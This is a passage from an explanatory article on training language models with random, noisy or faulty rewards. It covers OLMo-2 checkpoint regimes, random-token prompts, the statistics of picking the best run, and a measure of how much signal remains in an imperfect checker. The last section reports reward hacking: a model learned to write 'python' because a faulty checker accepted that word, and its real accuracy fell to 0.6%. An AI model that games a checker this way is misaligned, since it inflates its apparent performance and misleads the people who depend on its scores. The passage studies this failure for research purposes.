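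They applied the probe to 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints and describe three regimes, illustrated here by one checkpoint each. Gains are averages in points.

| Regime | Training so far | Starting score, % | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens (end of pretraining) | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5 | 85.9 | 26.8 |

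The change from dormant to receptive is large, but it can't be seen in the starting score. Two intermediate checkpoints both started at 3.5%, yet training with correct rewards raised one to at most 8.5% and the other to as much as 55%.

The third regime is much less stable. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. It was above 10 at three checkpoints and negative at four. The mean over all 12 was about 3.7 points, no better than the 4.3 at the end of pretraining. Mid-training differed mainly in its extremes, with 15 of 96 runs ending at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 pretraining runs.

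Mid-training data also included problems similar to the test problems. In most cases, the model could not have recalled a specific answer to the new test problems, but familiarity with the type of problem could still have helped.

### Prompts made of random words

The researchers also tested whether the training questions need to make sense. They took the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5%, and trained it with random rewards on five kinds of prompt. The first four included an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. All tests used real math problems.

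| Training prompts | Runs | Average final score, % | Best final score, % | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 32 | 14.0 | 78.0 | 3 | 15 |
| Math problems with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6 | 55.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Exam questions from other subjects | 16 | 23.3 | 86.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 17.5 | 68.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

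So a run could reach 68.5% without seeing a meaningful math problem in training. The model can't have learned to solve problems from random tokens, so the instruction must have prompted it to write something like a solution. Chance rewards then reinforced a way of writing that worked on real problems.

But the instruction mainly made the model change more. With it, the scores of 16 of the 32 random-token runs moved up or down by over 10 points, compared with none of the 32 without it, a highly significant difference. Four runs with the instruction had large gains, compared with none without it, but this difference is not significant (p = 0.125). The average score with the instruction fell below its starting point.

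### The best run and the average run

Mao and colleagues define their measure by the average run, but several of their main charts show the best run. Finding the best run requires scoring every run against the right answers, which reintroduces the correctness information that was excluded from training.

Choosing one of *N* runs conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, which is 3 bits for eight runs and 5 for 32. As Mao and colleagues point out, this bound doesn't limit how much the choice can raise the score. Suppose random training teaches a two-label classifier the usual labels in half of all runs and swapped labels in the other half. The average accuracy is 50%, but one bit is enough to choose a run with 100% accuracy over one with 0%.

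Picking the best run lets in some luck on the test questions, but too little to explain a rise from 13.5% to 77.5%. If eight runs all guessed at 200 yes/no questions, the best would typically score about 55%. The best run shows that training without correct rewards can lead to a high score, though the average is needed to tell whether it usually does. Choosing the run on one set of questions and testing it on another would remove the luck, but the choice would still depend on knowing the correct answers.

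Choosing when to stop has the same effect. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 35 reached 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at that level at the end.

The scores of those 15 runs also depend heavily on the answer format. The main scoring rule accepts a number in several places in the response. Under a stricter rule, which requires the answer on a separate line in the requested form, all 15 runs fall below 50%, and 11 fall to zero. The strict rule can reject correct solutions. One test question asks for Victor's change when he buys 3 pages at $8 each and pays $84. A model trained on the exam questions from other subjects correctly worked out $60 but left out the required marker. That model scored 86.5% under the main rule and zero under the strict one.

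### When the checker is only partly wrong

A coin flip says nothing about correctness, but a faulty checker usually says something. Let the false positive rate be the share of wrong responses that earn a reward, and the false negative rate the share of right responses that don't. Gupta and Joshi describe the strength of the remaining signal by

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

This is the difference between the average reward for a right response and for a wrong one.

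| Checker | False positives, % | False negatives, % | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips 40% of rewards | 40 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Rewards only wrong answers | 100 | 100 | −1 |

When both error rates equal *p*, *J* is 1 − 2*p*, the same factor by which random flips weaken the link between inputs and labels in supervised training. If *J* is positive, the average update still points in the right direction, so such errors should mostly slow learning down.

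In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi include, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were flipped. The model kept about 95% of the improvement with only a fifth of the signal (60% correct rewards minus 40% wrong ones). A high score after such training is not evidence of a shortcut, because the correct rewards still outnumbered the wrong ones.

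When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 50% of questions, the model learned nothing. That seems to contradict the gain Shao and colleagues found with coin-flip rewards, but the experiments used different models and training algorithms. Lv and colleagues also flipped the reward for every response to an affected question, so all the wrong responses earned a reward and none of the right ones did.

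*J* doesn't predict every outcome, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where *J* is still 0.4. Noise on individual responses can also do more harm than noise on whole groups. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups left the best result within 2 points of clean training.

The most damaging errors are those a model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing "python", and it reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. If only 1% of wrong responses contain such a word at first, and the checker makes no other mistakes, *J* starts at 0.99. But rewarding these responses makes the word more common, so the false positive rate rises during training. A model that learns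 to write the word has learned a shortcut, just like a model that relies on an artifact in a dataset.
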